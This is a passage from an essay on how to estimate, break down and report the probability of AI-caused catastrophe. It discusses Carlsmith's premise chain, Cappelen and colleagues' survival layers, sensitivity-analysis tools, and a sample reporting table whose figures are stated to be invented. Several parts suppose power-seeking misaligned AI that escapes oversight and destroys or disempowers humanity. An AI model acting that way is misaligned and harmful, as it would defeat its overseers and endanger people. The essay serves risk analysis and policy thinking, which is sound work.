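Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Readers who disagree can say which estimate they dispute, which is much harder when they see only the total. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total. If he had become certain of the first two premises and left his other estimates unchanged, the product would have been only 9.9%. So unless he had also added scenarios outside the list, he must have become more pessimistic about alignment or about what follows from its failure, not only about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

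Carlsmith acknowledges several weaknesses in his method. When he used low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. People may set the later premises too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Ten premises at 95% each multiply to only about 60%, so someone could lower the estimate for almost any risk by splitting it into more premises. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

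Carlsmith's 5% also covers only part of the total. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, and forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power. B could accept a figure like Carlsmith's for misaligned AI and still put the total at 20%, mostly from power concentration. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is probably an estimate of the total, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Carlsmith's figure.

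Halving the probability of any one of the six premises halves the total to about 2.6%, whether the third falls from 40% to 20% or the sixth from 95% to 47.5%. For policy, it matters which premise someone can change. Alignment research might reduce the third, liability laws could weaken the incentives in the second, and a well-prepared emergency response could reduce the fifth. No law will do much about the sixth, because it is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be.

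In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI. Governments may ban the research. Powerful AI may have aims that don't lead it to destroy us, or people may be able to detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these protections fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous ones failed. If each protection has a 90% chance of holding, the risk is 0.01%. At 50% it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is about 66%.

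Small disagreements about the layers can therefore produce large disagreements about the total. A person who puts each layer's chance of holding between 5% and 25% gets a risk between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, which seems to be a slip, since that would require a 30% chance of each layer holding.) Cappelen and colleagues also define the event unusually. They consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not a future in which AI holds political control and people remain free in their private lives, so their percentages aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, which only run to 2070.

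Cappelen and colleagues' most useful point for policy is that different hopes for survival call for different actions. People who rely on oversight should try hard to prevent accidents. But a frightening accident may be what persuades governments to ban dangerous research, so people who rely on a ban have reason to worry about safety measures that prevent small accidents without solving the larger problem. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for it. These people may also prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing models in advance. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should let a given accident happen, since preventing it may barely affect the chance of a ban and would avoid real harm.

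One of their illustrative characters gives a technical barrier a 10% chance of saving humanity, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which leaves a risk of 21.6%. A second person who swaps two of these figures, giving a ban 50% and alignment 20%, gets the same total, because the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. Suppose a program of accident prevention raises the chance that oversight works from 40% to 50% but halves the chance of a ban. The first person's estimate of the risk falls slightly, to about 20.3%, while the second's rises to 27%. So with estimates built from stages, as with those built from causes, people who agree on the total can have reason to disagree about a policy.

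### A map with a sensitivity analysis

Software can do this arithmetic. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an interactive tree on which users choose an event and a period, then enter their own probabilities for different kinds of future. The tree first separates worlds in which AI makes the event more likely from worlds in which it doesn't, then separates dangers that come mostly from a single AI system from those that come from several. The team that built it says the exercise made them take more seriously the danger of a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI making a mistake.

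A sensitivity analysis shows how much a small change to each entry would change the total. Another tool compares two people's trees and shows which disagreements account for the gap between their totals. Agreeing on one branch can push the totals further apart, for example when a pessimist adopts an optimist's estimate on the one branch where the optimist is gloomier. Users can also enter ranges and see which range contributes most to the uncertainty of the result.

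These tools are good for understanding a total, but they need some adapting before they can help anyone choose a policy. In Carlsmith's chain, a sensitivity analysis of this kind would rank the two premises at 40% highest, because raising either by one percentage point raises the result by about 0.13 points, compared with 0.05 for the premise at 95%. That doesn't show which premise a government can change. In the choice between the project and dispersal, moving one point from power concentration to misalignment leaves the total unchanged but shifts the comparison between the two policies by 2.3 points. A policymaker should therefore analyze the difference between two policies rather than the total.

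The basic tree also has no branch for misuse or power concentration. Commenters pointed out other omissions, including how suddenly AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will agree on a treaty. Herrington's team wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, but such a structure is hard to combine with branches that match particular policies. People deciding on a policy could draw their own smaller tree, with one branch for each risk they expect the policy to change.

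### A short form for reporting an estimate

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King avoids the term and recommends describing the risk more specifically. That would be an improvement, but people will probably keep asking for the number, so reporting a few other things with it seems more realistic.

The event, period and condition come first because writers, including professional forecasters, easily lose track of them. Shendruk correctly quotes Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later describes his estimate as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says that Dario Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, but his estimate was for things going "really, really badly". It then contrasts his figure with the experts' 2% for 2050, which is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth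 of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own expert panel is a better model. It gives separate figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and for slow and rapid progress in AI, so readers can see what the experts are estimating, by when and on what assumption. For choosing a policy, though, the most useful figure is the probability of catastrophe if that policy is adopted. Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for "action-conditional doom" in the thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, and Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the overall probability.

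Analyst A's report might begin, "I estimate a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe that is irreversible by the end of 2050, and I could defend any figure from 10% to 35%. My estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds smarter-than-human AI, and I assume that governments and companies carry on roughly as they are." A table would give the remaining figures, with ranges in brackets and central estimates that add up to 20%.

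| Cause | Points | Of which sudden | Multiplier, national project | Multiplier, wide dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 14 (11–15) | 10 (6–12) | 0.5 (0.4–0.8) | 1.2 (1–1.4) |
| Misuse | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–3) | 0.6 (0.5–0.8) | 1.5 (1.2–2) |
| Power concentration | 1 (0.5–4) | 0.5 (0–2) | 2 (1.2–3) | 0.4 (0.3–0.6) |
| Structural failure | 2 (1–3) | 0.5 (0–1) | 1 (0.9–1.1) | 1.1 (1–1.2) |

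These numbers are also invented, and a real analyst's would be guesses too, but other people can dispute each guess separately. An engineer who has worked on secret government projects may have good reason to think 0.5 is too hopeful without having any opinion about the probability of extinction. No experiment can measure the total, but some of the multipliers can be partly tested, for example by checking whether an open-weight model gives criminals anything they couldn't already get.

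Most people won't fill in a table like this, and they don't need all of it for a single decision. Someone deciding on the national project could skip the column on speed and estimate only how the project would affect misalignment and power concentration, where A and B disagree most. Leaving a cell blank would also be better than inventing a figure. If ten experts all left the row on power concentration blank, the official would know to spend her research money there.
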